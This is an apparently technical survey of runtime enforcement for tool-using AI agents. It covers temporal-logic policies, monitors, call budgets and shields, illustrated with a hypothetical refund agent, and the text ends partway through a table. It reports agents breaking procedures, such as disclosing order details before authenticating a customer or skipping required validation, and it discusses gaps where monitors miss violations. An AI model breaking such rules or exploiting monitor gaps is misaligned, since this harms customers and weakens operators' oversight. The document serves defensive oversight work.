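# Runtime enforcement that halts an AI agent once its remaining actions cannot satisfy a policy

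## What it means for a policy violation to become unavoidable

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to look up a record, send a message or move money. Companies that deploy agents set rules for how the agents use these tools. Many rules govern the order of the calls or require the agent to do something before it stops, so whether the agent kept them depends on the whole sequence. Runtime enforcement means checking such rules while the agent is working and intervening when the agent is about to break one. Sometimes an enforcement program can determine, well before the agent stops, that nothing the agent could still do would satisfy the rules. It can then refuse the next call or halt the agent.

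The idea comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that analyzes a system's executions as the system produces them. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) contrasts this with model checking, which explores every state of a system's model in advance. Since late 2025, several research groups have applied runtime verification to language-model agents.

### The agent loop and its trace

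An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instruction and everything that has happened since, then writes a proposed call with a tool's name and values for its arguments. The software around the model extracts the call from the text and passes it to the tool. The tool runs, makes any changes to the outside world, and returns a result. The software appends that result to the text the model reads next, and the loop repeats. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for writing procedural rules, records each pass as the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), an enforcement system for agents that follow company manuals, adds a special call, "done", with which the agent ends its own work.

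A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the end of the agent's actions. Its trace is the recorded sequence of calls and results, and a prefix is the part of the trace observed so far. A program that sits between the model and the tools can stop a proposed call before it has any effect, but once the call executes, it stays in the trace permanently.

A policy specifies which complete traces are acceptable. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and gives a verdict on the policy. Bollig's monitors have three verdicts (satisfied, violated and undecided). A verdict of satisfied or violated never changes, because it holds for every way the execution could continue. An enforcer is a monitor that can also refuse a call and let the run continue, change the call, or halt the run. Security engineers have long used the term "reference monitor" for a trusted component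 that every sensitive operation must pass through and that the supervised program cannot bypass. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its enforcer for agents on that model.

All of this depends on what the trace contains. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from three public benchmarks through a monitor and found that the recordings rarely include approvals and never include timestamps. One of their rules requires an approval before any destructive action. The traces in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, contain no approvals, so a rule of this type raises an alarm on every risky action, approved or not. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their monitor cannot take into account what a script computes internally, because it never appears as a tool call.

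### What a check on single calls misses

Many guardrails for agents inspect only the pending call. Typical rules deny any transfer above a set amount or restrict the agent to a list of permitted tools. These rules work against the threats they target, and Kekatos and colleagues grant that some of these systems keep a little state and can, with enough custom code, cover rules about history too. But a call may be dangerous because of facts it doesn't contain, such as where a payee's details came from or that nobody approved a deletion.

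*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test case from a customer-service benchmark. A customer asks to return a digital camera and gives the order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. Although the agent ran under DynaGuard, a guardrail model that judges an agent's output against written policies, it immediately fetched the order details and disclosed them without authenticating the customer. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the difficulty, because fetching an order is an ordinary part of the job and was wrong here only because the agent had not made the earlier call to confirm identity.

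Li and colleagues give a case with higher stakes, based on a recorded benchmark run. An agent processing dashcam video for a driving system estimated the camera's motion, then used the estimate to pick out moving objects. The policy required the agent to validate the estimate before any later step used it, but the agent skipped this check. Each call looked fine, and the final output passed its format check even though it relied on the unvalidated estimate.

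Duties are even harder to enforce, because when an agent fails to do something, there is no offending call to refuse. An open duty is an action that the policy requires before the run ends and that the agent has not yet done. Li and colleagues block a pending call when its precondition fails, but wait until the run ends to check duties that depend on a later step. Elkoussy and Perez also wait, arguing that no partial run can violate a requirement that something eventually happen. That holds for a run of unlimited length, where the missing action could always come next. But real runs usually have a call budget, which is a maximum number of tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez allowed their agents between 20 and 60 calls, depending on task difficulty. Under a budget, a duty can become impossible to meet before the run ends.

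### A notation for order and duty

Researchers usually write these policies in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. The standard version describes executions that never end, but agents stop, so the version for finite traces suits them. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) applies that version to business processes. Four operators are enough for most policies on agents. In the table, ¬ means "not", and "remaining steps" include the current one.

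| Operator | Holds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always, G p | p holds at all remaining steps | G ¬delete: the agent never deletes anything |
| Eventually, F p | p holds at one or more remaining steps | F book: the agent makes a booking before the run ends |
| Until, p U q | q holds at some remaining step, and p at every step before it | ¬pay U approve: an approval does arrive, and the agent pays nothing before it |
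| Weak until, p W q | p U q holds, or p holds to the end | ¬book W check: the agent books nothing before it has checked the distance |

"Until" and "weak until" differ only when the awaited event never happens. Anand and colleagues use "weak until" in a business travel policy that requires a distance check before any booking. A run with no check and no booking satisfies that rule. Because a run in which the agent checks the distance and then stops also satisfies it, they use "eventually" to add a separate requirement that the agent complete the booking the user asked for.

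A formula can also combine operators. Elkoussy and Perez write G(search → F cite), where the arrow means "if … then", to require a cite call at some point after each search call. One citation after three searches satisfies this rule.

A monitor can check a policy without rereading the whole trace at each step, because every formula in this logic has an equivalent finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and event. De Giacomo and colleagues provide a direct translation. The automaton for ¬book W check needs three states, labelled here "waiting" (the starting state), "checked" and "broken". A distance check moves it from "waiting" to "checked", and a booking moves it from "waiting" to "broken". Once it enters either of those states, it stays there. All other calls, such as hotel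 searches, leave the state unchanged.

The state thus records only the information about the trace that is relevant to the policy. It cannot store an unlimited range of names or amounts, so systems for agents do some additional bookkeeping. Anand and colleagues track each route separately, so that a check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, keep running totals outside the automaton and give it only the results of comparisons, such as whether a refund is within its limit.

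### The refund agent

A hypothetical agent illustrates the later distinctions. It handles refund requests for an online shop, one order per run, and has four tools. Lookup retrieves the order, verify confirms the customer's identity, refund pays the money back, and notify sends the customer a notice of the refund. The agent may make at most five calls in a run. Ending the run does not count as a call, and nothing can undo a refund.

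The policy has two rules:

- ¬refund W verify: no refund may precede verification.
- G(refund → F notify): a notice must follow every refund before the run ends.

In both formulas, a tool's name stands for a call that has run and returned a result confirming success. If notify returns an error, the agent has used one of its five calls and still has not notified the customer. A notice sent before the refund does not count, but a single notice sent after two refunds satisfies the requirement for both. A run of lookup, verify, refund and notify complies. So does a run of one lookup, since neither rule requires a refund.

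The rules resemble those in Xiao and colleagues' running example, where a refund needs prior approval. After each refund, the agent must also send a confirmation, which stays pending until sent.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

People who call a violation unavoidable may have any of three claims in mind, and an enforcer needs different information to establish each.

In the strictest sense, a violation is unavoidable when no compliant continuation exists, meaning no sequence of further calls and results would make the whole trace satisfy the policy. Formally, a prefix u is a bad prefix if the trace uv violates the policy for every possible continuation v. If the refund agent pays out before verifying the customer, it has produced a bad prefix, because no later call can put the verification before the refund. If the agent pays out after verification but hasn't yet sent a notice, stopping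 there would violate the second rule, but sending the notice would still satisfy it. De Giacomo and colleagues call the first condition a permanent violation and the second a temporary one.

A prefix is bad if every continuation that the tools and budget permit would violate the policy. This includes continuations the model would never choose and those that need every result to turn out well, so an enforcer can apply the test without information about how the model usually behaves.

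A weaker claim is that the agent cannot guarantee compliance against its environment, which is whatever decides the results of its calls, such as the services behind the tools and the people who answer requests. Suppose the refund agent has verified the customer and paid the refund, but the mail service behind notify may be down for the rest of the run. The agent can still comply if the message goes through, but no choice of calls ensures that it will. To guarantee compliance, the agent needs a strategy, a way of choosing each call based on the trace so far, that keeps the policy whatever results come back. The states from which it has such a strategy form the winning region. A shield is an enforcer that uses a model of the environment to permit only actions after which the agent can still keep the policy.

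The literature does not always distinguish between two tests for an unavoidable violation. Anand and colleagues describe a call as safe if a complete trace that complies with the policy is still possible after it. This is the test for a bad prefix. They then compute safety in a game between agent and environment, where a call is unsafe if it leads to a violation "immediately or later unavoidably". The two tests can classify the same call differently when a result is uncertain.

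What an agent can guarantee also depends on how hostile one assumes its environment to be. If every booking attempt may fail forever, an agent required to make a booking cannot guarantee compliance even at its first step, and a shield built on that assumption would be useless. Xiao and colleagues address this by stating their assumptions explicitly, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorization data. The agent has to meet its obligations only while those assumptions hold.

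The remaining claim is that a violation is probable. It requires probabilities for both the agent's choices and the results, so it applies to one agent in one setting. Xiao and colleagues cite ProbGuard, which estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent and intervenes when the risk reaches a threshold. If the refund agent has paid a verified customer, has calls left and uses a mail service that never fails, but its model forgets the notice in nine runs out of ten, a violation is likely even though the agent could avoid it with a single call. With a careful model and a mail service that fails once in a million runs, the agent cannot guarantee compliance, but the risk of a violation is negligible. A probable violation and the loss of the guarantee therefore do not imply each other, but a bad prefix implies both.

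### Failing the task is something else

A prediction that the run will fail its task is different from all three, because task success depends on whether the user gets what they asked for, which the policy may not cover. The refund agent that looks up an order and then stops has complied with both rules but left a customer who was owed money without a refund. An agent that pays the right person without verifying them has completed the task and violated the policy.

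Elkoussy and Perez use two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code to show that an agent can answer correctly and still break procedural rules. In one run, the agent searched the files and read them. In the other, it gave the same correct answer without retrieving anything, and broke all three procedural rules in force. Xiao and colleagues report an earlier finding that 83% of a set of Claude runs with full marks for the outcome in a customer-service benchmark still broke a procedural rule. Such violations may be minor. In Xiao and colleagues' own measurements on the same benchmark, 97–99% of the successful runs by Claude 3.7, an older model, broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn.

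A policy can include the task, as when Anand and colleagues make the booking itself a duty. A run that can no longer deliver the booking then also has a bad prefix. If the policy leaves the task out, forecasts of failure usually come from a predictor trained on earlier runs, which can be wrong about a run that was going to succeed. Halting a run that would have complied or succeeded is a false halt. An enforcer that halts only on bad prefixes never stops a run that would have complied, provided that the formula expresses the intended rule and the trace is complete. An enforcer that halts because compliance is not guaranteed, or because the risk is high, will sometimes stop a run that would have complied.

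## Detecting that no compliant continuation is left

An enforcer that halts only on bad prefixes must recognize them without trying every continuation, since there are usually infinitely many. Two algorithms do this with a finite check. One compiles the policy into an automaton before the run and finds the states from which compliance is impossible. The other rewrites the policy after each call into what the rest of the run must satisfy, then tests whether any sequence of calls could satisfy it. Both allow continuations of any length, so if the agent has a limit on calls, the enforcer needs one further calculation to account for it.

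### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Researchers call a prefix good if every full trace that begins with it satisfies the policy, and bad if none does. A prefix is ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad, so further monitoring cannot settle whether the policy will be satisfied. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* that many prefixes are none of these, because the question is still open but further events could settle it.

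LTL3, a three-valued version of linear temporal logic, assigns a verdict to each prefix of a run: true if every continuation satisfies the property, false if none does, and "?" otherwise. A prefix that no further events can decide, called an ugly prefix, therefore gets the same "?" as one that the next event might decide.

LTL3 assumes that continuations are infinite, which suits servers and controllers because they have no planned end. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) defend this assumption for monitoring in general. They argue that a monitor sees only a finite part of a system's behavior, but the behavior itself is infinite, so a logic of completed finite traces describes the wrong thing. This premise doesn't hold for most agents, because their runs end. Business processes also end, so De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf and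 LDLf Monitoring*, monitor them with LTLf, the finite-trace version of the logic.

The choice of logic can change the verdict. Suppose one rule requires a backup after every edit, G(edit → F backup), and another requires an edit to the change log after every backup, G(backup → F edit). An infinite run can satisfy both rules by alternating edits and backups forever, so LTL3 never reports a violation. But a finite run that contains either call must break one of the rules, because the agent makes one call at a time and the last edit or backup will lack the call that should follow it. The first edit therefore produces a bad prefix that only a finite-trace monitor can detect.

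When traces are finite, a run may end after any prefix. A monitor can therefore determine whether the run would comply if it stopped now and whether any continuation could change that. The combinations of these two answers give four verdicts.

| Verdict | If the run stops now | Could a continuation change this? | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | It complies | No | The rule ¬refund W verify, after a successful verification |
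| Currently satisfied | It complies | Yes | The whole policy, after one lookup |
| Currently violated | It does not comply | Yes | The whole policy, after a verified refund with no notice yet |
| Permanently violated | It does not comply | No | The whole policy, after a refund without verification |

A bad prefix is one with the verdict "permanently violated". An enforcer that also halted on "currently violated" would stop the refund agent after every legitimate refund, before it could send the notice.

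### Marking the states that lead nowhere

Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, compare the two algorithms. The standard one works on a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each state and event. It proceeds as follows:

1. Translate the policy into an automaton that accepts exactly the complete traces that satisfy it. If the run stops in an accepting state, it has complied.
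2. For each state, find all the states that some sequence of events can reach from it.
3. Label each accepting state "permanently satisfied" if every state reachable from it is accepting, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. Label each non-accepting state "permanently violated" if no accepting state is reachable from it, and "currently violated" otherwise.
4. During the run, follow the transition for each new event and read the label of the state it leads to.

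The refund agent's two rules together need four states. The table gives the next state after each successful call. Lookups and failed calls leave the state unchanged.

| State | Accepting? | After verify | After refund | After notify | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (start) | Yes | Verified | Broken | Unverified | Currently satisfied |
| Verified | Yes | Verified | Notice owed | Verified | Currently satisfied |
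| Notice owed | No | Notice owed | Notice owed | Verified | Currently violated |
| Broken | No | Broken | Broken | Broken | Permanently violated |

No state has the label "permanently satisfied", because a verified customer's agent can always issue another refund and then fail to send the notice.

The LTL3 version needs a longer construction, which Chen and colleagues summarize. It starts with two automata for infinite traces, one for the policy and one for its negation. In each, the algorithm marks the states from which the automaton can still accept an infinite trace. It then treats the marked states as the accepting states of an ordinary finite automaton, makes both automata deterministic and runs them side by side. When the policy's automaton is no longer in an accepting state, no continuation can satisfy the policy, and the monitor outputs false. The translation De Giacomo and colleagues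 use for finite traces avoids automata for infinite traces.

Almost all the computation happens before the run, when the automaton is built. The number of states can be doubly exponential in the formula's length n, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. During the run, each call takes one table lookup, however long the trace has become. The refund automaton has only four states, far below the worst case, as expected for two short rules.

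### Rewriting the policy after each call

The alternative is formula progression, which needs no automaton. After each event, it replaces the current formula with one that the rest of the run must satisfy. The table gives the result for the four operators when p and q are simple facts about the current call.

| Formula | What remains if the run continues | Condition for compliance if the run ends here |
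|---|---|---|
| G p | G p if p holds now, otherwise false | p holds now |
| F p | Nothing if p holds now, otherwise F p | p holds now |
| p U q | Nothing if q holds now; p U q if only p holds; otherwise false | q holds now |
| p W q | Nothing if q holds now; p W q if only p holds; otherwise false | p or q holds now |

Winkler and colleagues apply the rules twice to each event. They first assume that the event ends the run, which gives true if stopping there would comply and false otherwise. They then assume that the run continues, which gives the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. If stopping would not comply, a solver checks whether any finite trace satisfies this formula. The verdict is "currently violated" if one does and "permanently violated" if none does. If stopping would comply, the solver instead checks whether any trace violates the formula. The verdict is "currently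 satisfied" if one does and "permanently satisfied" if none does. An enforcer that only needs to find bad prefixes can omit this last check.

For the refund agent, the starting formula is (¬refund W verify) ∧ G(refund → F notify), where ∧ means "and". A lookup leaves it unchanged. A successful verification satisfies the left-hand rule, leaving G(refund → F notify). A refund then requires a later notice, so the formula becomes F notify ∧ G(refund → F notify). The run would not comply if it stopped here, but a single notice would satisfy the formula, so the verdict is "currently violated". If the agent had issued the refund before verifying, the left-hand rule would have become false, making the whole formula false.

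In that last case the contradiction is visible in the formula, but often it is not. After the first edit in the backup example, the remainder is F backup ∧ G(edit → F backup) ∧ G(backup → F edit). No part of it is false, and ordinary logical simplification won't reduce it to false. Only a solver that reasons about whole finite traces will find that none satisfies it. The solver also needs the constraint that two calls never occupy the same step, since a step that was both an edit and a backup would satisfy both rules at once.

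Amjad and colleagues prove that progression agrees exactly with LTL3 if the program recognizes every formula that is always true and every one that is always false. A program that simplifies only locally can miss such formulas. For example, "a holds at the next step, or a does not hold at the next step" is trivially true, but the program will not reduce it to true until it processes another event. They suggest that developers can either use a complete test, which takes more computation, or accept an incomplete simplifier. An incomplete simplifier can make an enforcer halt late, possibly after the run is already over, but it doesn't cause false halts because the program still reports a violation only when there is one.

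Amjad and colleagues also discuss why a monitor cannot in general combine separate verdicts on the parts of a formula into a verdict on the whole. In the backup example, the edit rule and the backup rule each always have a compliant continuation when the enforcer monitors them separately. It can detect the conflict only by testing them together.

### What the check costs

Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) show in *From propositional to first-order monitoring* that the prefix problem, deciding whether a given prefix is bad or whether it is good for a given formula, is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it with memory that grows at most polynomially with the input, and it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within such a limit. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

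The proof relates the prefix problem to satisfiability, the question of whether any trace satisfies a formula. A prefix is bad for a policy φ exactly when no trace satisfies both φ and a formula that fixes each event of the prefix in order, so a program that tests satisfiability can also find bad prefixes. Conversely, a formula φ is unsatisfiable exactly when a single arbitrary event is a bad prefix for the policy "φ holds from the next step on". The two problems are therefore equally hard, and satisfiability was already known to be PSPACE-complete. Bauer and colleagues give the proof for infinite traces, but the same steps work for finite ones.

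Progression does this work during the run. Each rewriting step is fast but can double the formula's length, so in theory the formula can grow exponentially with the length of the trace. Simplification usually prevents this. Winkler and colleagues note that with suitable simplification, a policy has only finitely many remainders, each of which corresponds to a state of the automaton. The same remainders therefore recur, so a program can store the solver's answers and reuse them. In effect, progression builds only the parts of the automaton that the run visits.

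Winkler and colleagues compared the two approaches on two collections of formulas. The first came from a competition for tools that generate programs from specifications, and supplied 4,471 pairs of a formula and a 500-event trace. For the second, they used a mining tool to extract the rules that each of a set of public business-process event logs appeared to follow, and joined all the rules for a log into one long formula. They monitored each of these formulas against randomly chosen traces from its log, for 3,637 pairs in total. Every method had 180 seconds per pair. They also tested a combined method, which starts with progression while a separate thread builds the automaton, and switches to the automaton if it is finished in time.

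Across both collections, progression completed 18% more pairs than the automaton method, and the combined method completed about 30% more. The difference was larger for the business rules, where the automaton method completed 2,621 pairs, progression 3,535 and the combined method 3,577. When the automaton method failed, it had almost always run out of time while building the automaton. When both methods finished, the automaton method was about twice as fast. The methods never gave different verdicts.

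Whenever progression timed out but the automaton method did not, the final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues think this is probably because proving that no satisfying trace exists is harder for their solver than finding one. An enforcer that relies on progression may therefore be slowest when it should halt the run.

For an agent with a handful of rules, these results favor the automaton, because it will be small and the developer can build it once and use it for every run. A long company manual is more like the mined business rules, for which the automaton often could not be built within the limit, so progression is probably the better choice there. Agent runs, at 60 calls or fewer in Elkoussy and Perez's tests, are also much shorter than the competition traces, so the formula has less time to grow. Progression can also report the verdict on each rule separately, whereas a single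 automaton for the whole policy does not show which rule the agent broke.

### Policies that never get a verdict

For some policies, a monitor can never reach a permanent verdict, however much computing time it has. One example is the refund agent's notice rule, G(refund → F notify). Like other duties, it can never be permanently violated on a run of unlimited length, because the notice could still come later. It can never be permanently satisfied either, because another refund could come next. Bollig calls a policy monitorable if every prefix has some finite extension that leads to a permanent verdict. The notice rule is not monitorable, because no prefix has such an extension.

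The textbook example of a non-monitorable policy is GF p, which requires p to happen infinitely often. Chen and colleagues give a practical version, in which a software component that registers for an event must receive notifications infinitely often. No finite observation can confirm or refute either policy. Bollig shows that safety and co-safety properties are always monitorable. In a safety property, such as G ¬delete, every violation has a bad prefix. In a co-safety property, such as F book, every satisfying trace has a good prefix. Some formulas in neither class are also monitorable. One is F p ∨ G r, meaning that p happens eventually or r holds throughout, because every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a permanent verdict.

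A policy can be monitorable and still never produce a verdict that an enforcer can act on. F book is monitorable, but on a run without a limit the only possible verdict is "satisfied". Chen and colleagues therefore compute which verdicts are still reachable, both for the policy as a whole and from each state of the monitor, so that developers don't write code for verdicts that never occur. For example, if a policy consists only of duties like F book, a command to halt on violation will never execute on a run without a limit.

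They also suggest removing a monitor from memory once it reaches a state from which no conclusive verdict is possible. Under LTL3, the refund agent's monitor reaches that state as soon as verification succeeds. Until then, an unverified refund could still violate the policy. Afterwards only the notice rule is left, and the verdict stays "?" forever. The optimization would therefore remove the monitor just before the agent issues the refund and has to send a notice.

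Winkler and colleagues state that every finite-trace formula is monitorable, which is true in the sense that every prefix receives one of the four verdicts and the verdict at the end of the run is final. But a permanent verdict may not arrive before then. Without a limit on calls, the verdict on the notice rule alternates between "currently satisfied" and "currently violated" for as long as the run lasts, and an enforcer never detects that a notice has become impossible.

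### Counting the calls that are left

A call budget makes it possible to detect when a run has too few calls left to satisfy the policy. For each state q of the automaton, let d(q) be the smallest number of calls needed to reach an accepting state from q, or infinity if none is reachable. If the run is in state q with k calls left, a compliant continuation exists exactly when d(q) ≤ k, so the prefix is bad when d(q) > k. The marking algorithm covers the special case in which d(q) is infinite.

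A program computes the distances in one pass over the automaton before the run. It gives every accepting state distance 0, then works backwards along the transitions, giving distance 1 to the remaining states that lead directly to an accepting state, distance 2 to those one step further back, and so on. During the run, the enforcer only has to compare two numbers. In the refund automaton, "unverified" and "verified" have distance 0, "notice owed" has distance 1 and "broken" has infinite distance.

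Suppose the refund agent wastes two of its five calls. Its first lookup fails because the order number is wrong, and its first verification attempt fails because the customer mistypes a code.

| Call | Result | State afterwards | Distance | Calls left | Bad prefix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lookup | Error | Unverified | 0 | 4 | No |
| 2. Lookup | Success | Unverified | 0 | 3 | No |
| 3. Verify | Error | Unverified | 0 | 2 | No |
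| 4. Verify | Success | Verified | 0 | 1 | No |
| 5. Refund | Success | Notice owed | 1 | 0 | Yes |

After four calls, the agent has verified the customer and broken no rule, so it would comply if it stopped there. A refund as the fifth call would be in the right order, but the agent would then owe a notice and have no calls left to send it. A monitor that reads only completed calls would report the violation after the money had gone. The enforcer must therefore check the refund call before it executes. It looks up the state that a successful refund would lead to and compares that state's distance, 1, with the number of calls that would remain, 0. Because the distance is greater, it refuses the refund.

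The enforcer cannot determine in advance whether the refund will succeed. If the call failed, the state would remain "verified" and the run would comply. Refusing is still sensible, because the call is harmless only if it fails. In general, the right assumption about results depends on how far the environment can be expected to produce favorable ones, which is the problem that shields address.

If the first verification had succeeded, the refund would have been the fourth call, with one call left for the notice. The enforcer would allow the refund but would then have to refuse everything except notify, because even a harmless lookup would use up the last call. If notify then returned an error, the prefix would become bad even though the agent had chosen every call correctly.

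A policy with more duties can trigger a halt earlier. Suppose the shop has already granted the refund and adds the rule F refund, which requires the agent to pay it before the run ends. From "unverified", the shortest compliant path now takes three calls: verify, refund and notify. In the run above, the agent is still unverified after its third call and has only two calls left. The prefix is already bad, so the enforcer can halt the run then instead of waiting to refuse the fifth call.

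The distances are correct only if the transitions match what the agent can do. In the standard definition of the logic, several facts may hold at the same step, so a translation tool may include a transition for a step that is both a refund and a notice. An agent that makes one call per step cannot take that transition, and counting it will make some distances too short, so the enforcer will miss some bad prefixes. The developer should remove such transitions, along with those for any tool that is unavailable in a particular run. Without notify, for example, "notice owed" has infinite distance, and the enforcer should refuse every refund from the start.

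Bollig handles this kind of knowledge in general by defining verdicts relative to a model of the system. The monitor checks only continuations that the model allows, so it can sometimes reach a verdict earlier than a monitor that treats the system as a black box. In one of his examples, the model allows either an error or a harmless event, but never both. As soon as the monitor observes the harmless event, it can report that no error will happen. A call budget is a simple model of this type, and it guarantees a permanent verdict on every policy by the last call.

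The program also has to compute distances for the whole policy. Suppose that after each refund the shop requires, besides the notice, a fresh lookup to confirm that the payment appears in the record. With one call left after a refund, each rule has distance 1, so separate monitors would detect no problem, even though the agent needs two calls. Adding the distances would be unreliable because a single call can sometimes fulfill two duties. Separate monitors never cause a false halt here, since the whole policy always needs at least as many calls as its most demanding rule. But they may detect a bad prefix too late, and a developer whose policy is too long for a single automaton may have to accept that.

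Progression can handle the budget within the formula. The logic's "weak next" operator requires a condition to hold at the next step if there is one. Five weak-next operators in a row, followed by "false", forbid a sixth step. Each rewriting step removes one operator, so the number left always equals the number of calls left, and the solver searches only continuations within that limit.

### Customer names and amounts

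So far each event has been one of a few fixed types. Real rules often compare values, for example by requiring that the notice go to the same customer who received the refund. If an agent handles several orders in one run, a notice to one customer must not satisfy the requirement to notify another.

Chen and colleagues describe a common solution for names and other identifiers, in which the monitoring program creates a separate copy of the automaton for each value, or combination of values, that appears in the trace. Each customer then has a separate state, but the copies share one call budget. If three customers are each owed a notice and each call can notify only one customer, each copy has a distance of 1 but the agent needs three calls. An enforcer that checks the copies separately would let the agent continue with only one call left.

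Bauer and colleagues take a more general approach and add variables to the logic itself. They developed their language for rules about Android apps, such as a ban on sending text messages to numbers outside the user's contacts. The rule applies to every number x that appears in a message event, and a small program looks up x in the contact database at that moment. This rule is easy to monitor because the trace becomes a bad prefix at the first message to an unknown number. But they prove that the prefix problem is undecidable for the language as a whole, meaning that no program can correctly decide, for every policy and every prefix, whether any continuation could satisfy the policy. A program can still check whether the trace so far satisfies a policy.

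They built a monitor anyway and proved that whenever it reports a violation, the prefix is bad, but they could not guarantee that it finds every bad prefix. They also compared it with progression on random traces of 100 events. For one policy, progression's rewritten formula kept accumulating redundant copies of the same condition, while the automaton-based monitor stayed roughly the same size.

Policies about amounts raise a different difficulty. Winkler and colleagues consider a policy in which a number x must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some point. If x is 0 at the first step and 3 at the second, no continuation can comply, because x has passed 2 and can't come back down. An automaton that tracks only whether x rose and whether x equals 2 does not detect this. It has a transition for a later step at which both are true, so it labels the state "currently violated" rather than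 permanently violated. Progression substitutes the actual value of x into the formula. The remaining formula requires x to exceed 3, keep rising and eventually equal 2, which an arithmetic solver finds unsatisfiable.

With arithmetic, too, the problem is undecidable in general, and the solver may run forever. Winkler and colleagues prove that progression always finishes for certain types of rule. One type compares rational-valued variables only with each other or with constants, such as a rule that a quantity never rises and never exceeds 30. Another allows integers, with equality, comparison with constants and conditions on remainders after division. On 36 formula-trace pairs from the literature, progression finished 32, their own version of the automaton method finished 19 and an existing tool finished 10. Progression finished every pair that an automaton method finished, though the sample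 is small and did not come from agents.

A running total of refunds falls outside both types because it adds each new payment to the previous sum. Xiao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by keeping separate totals outside the automaton. Their method always produces an answer, but it can miss bad prefixes, just as the automaton for x can. Suppose the policy requires the agent to pay a customer exactly €50 in total, and the agent has paid €60. No further refund can correct this, but an automaton whose only input is whether the total equals €50 still has a path to compliance and won't trigger a halt. The policy writer can close the gap by adding a rule that the total must never exceed €50, which the enforcer can check before each payment.

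## Shields that avoid states where compliance cannot be guaranteed

Counting the remaining calls doesn't protect the refund agent against a failed notice. If the agent pays a verified customer with its fourth call, it can send only one notice, and the run can comply only if that notice goes through. The call-counting test treats this as something the agent can choose, but it depends on the mail service.

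A shield has to account for every result that the proposed call and later calls might return. To build a shield, a developer needs a list of the results each tool can return and an algorithm for solving games.

### The safety game

In the game, two players alternate. The agent chooses a call, and the environment chooses its result. Treating a mail service's results as an opponent's moves is a way to cover all of them, including the worst, and does not imply that the service is hostile.

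Cano Córdoba (2025) formalizes this as a safety game in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*. The game has a finite set of states, a table of transitions, and a subset of states marked as safe. The agent wins if the game never leaves the safe states. A strategy may allow several actions in a state, and it is winning if the agent wins whichever allowed actions it takes and however the environment responds.

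The developer turns a policy into a safety game by combining each state of the policy's automaton with the state of the environment model. If the run has a call budget, the game state also includes the number of calls left. The game also covers duties, because a state is unsafe if the run is over and the automaton is not in an accepting state. Ending the run is one of the agent's moves, and a finished run stays in its final state.

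The following algorithm finds the winning region, the states from which a winning strategy exists:

1. Start with the set W of all safe states.
2. Remove from W every state where each of the agent's actions has at least one possible response that leads outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing. The states still in W are the winning region.

Let F be the set of safe states and δ(s, a, r) the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s and the environment responds with r. Then W₀ = F, and Wᵢ₊₁ contains the states s in Wᵢ that have some action a for which δ(s, a, r) is in Wᵢ for every response r.

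The algorithm must stop, because the number of states is finite and every pass except the last removes at least one. If the nth pass removes a state, the environment can force a violation from that state within n exchanges of moves. Each surviving state has an action that leads to a surviving state however the environment responds, so the agent can keep choosing such actions for as long as the game lasts. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes the same calculation as computing the attractor of the unsafe states, which is the set of states from which the environment can force the game into an unsafe one. According to Cano Córdoba, the computation takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of actions.

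The shield is a table that lists, for each state in the winning region, the actions for which every possible response keeps the game in that region. During a run, the software tracks the current state by following each executed call and its result through the game, as Anand and colleagues do for tool calls.

### The refund agent and an unreliable mail service

In the refund game, the state "broken" is unsafe, and so is "notice owed" once the run ends. Any call may fail, but only notify failures matter here, because a failed lookup, verification or refund creates no new duty. The actions the shield permits depend on how many times notify can fail.

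Suppose first that the notice can fail without limit. "Notice owed" with no calls left is unsafe from the start. The first pass removes "notice owed" with one call left, because a notice may fail, any other call uses up the budget, and ending the run leaves the customer without a notice. The second pass removes it with two calls left, and the third removes it with three. An agent can't have more than three calls left after a legitimate refund, because verification and the refund take at least two of its five. The "verified" states survive because the agent can safely end the run there, but a successful refund from any of them leads to a removed state, so the shield forbids every refund. If the policy also required the refund, no shield would exist.

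Now suppose at most one notice can fail in a run. The game state must record whether that failure has already happened. If it has not, "notice owed" with one call left is outside the winning region, because the only notice the agent can still send may fail. With two calls left, the state is inside the region, because if the first notice fails, the second is certain to succeed. A refund must therefore come no later than the third call, so that at least two calls remain. But if the agent sent a notice before the refund and that notice failed, no later notice can fail, so the shield permits a refund as the fourth call.

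The shield also restricts the calls after the refund. If the refund was the third call, the shield permits only notify next, because a lookup would leave only one call. If the refund was the second, the agent has one call to spare.

The table extends the calculation to other limits, assuming that no notice has failed yet.

| Notices that can fail in one run | Calls needed after a refund | Latest call at which the shield permits a refund |
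|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Fourth |
| At most one | 2 | Third |
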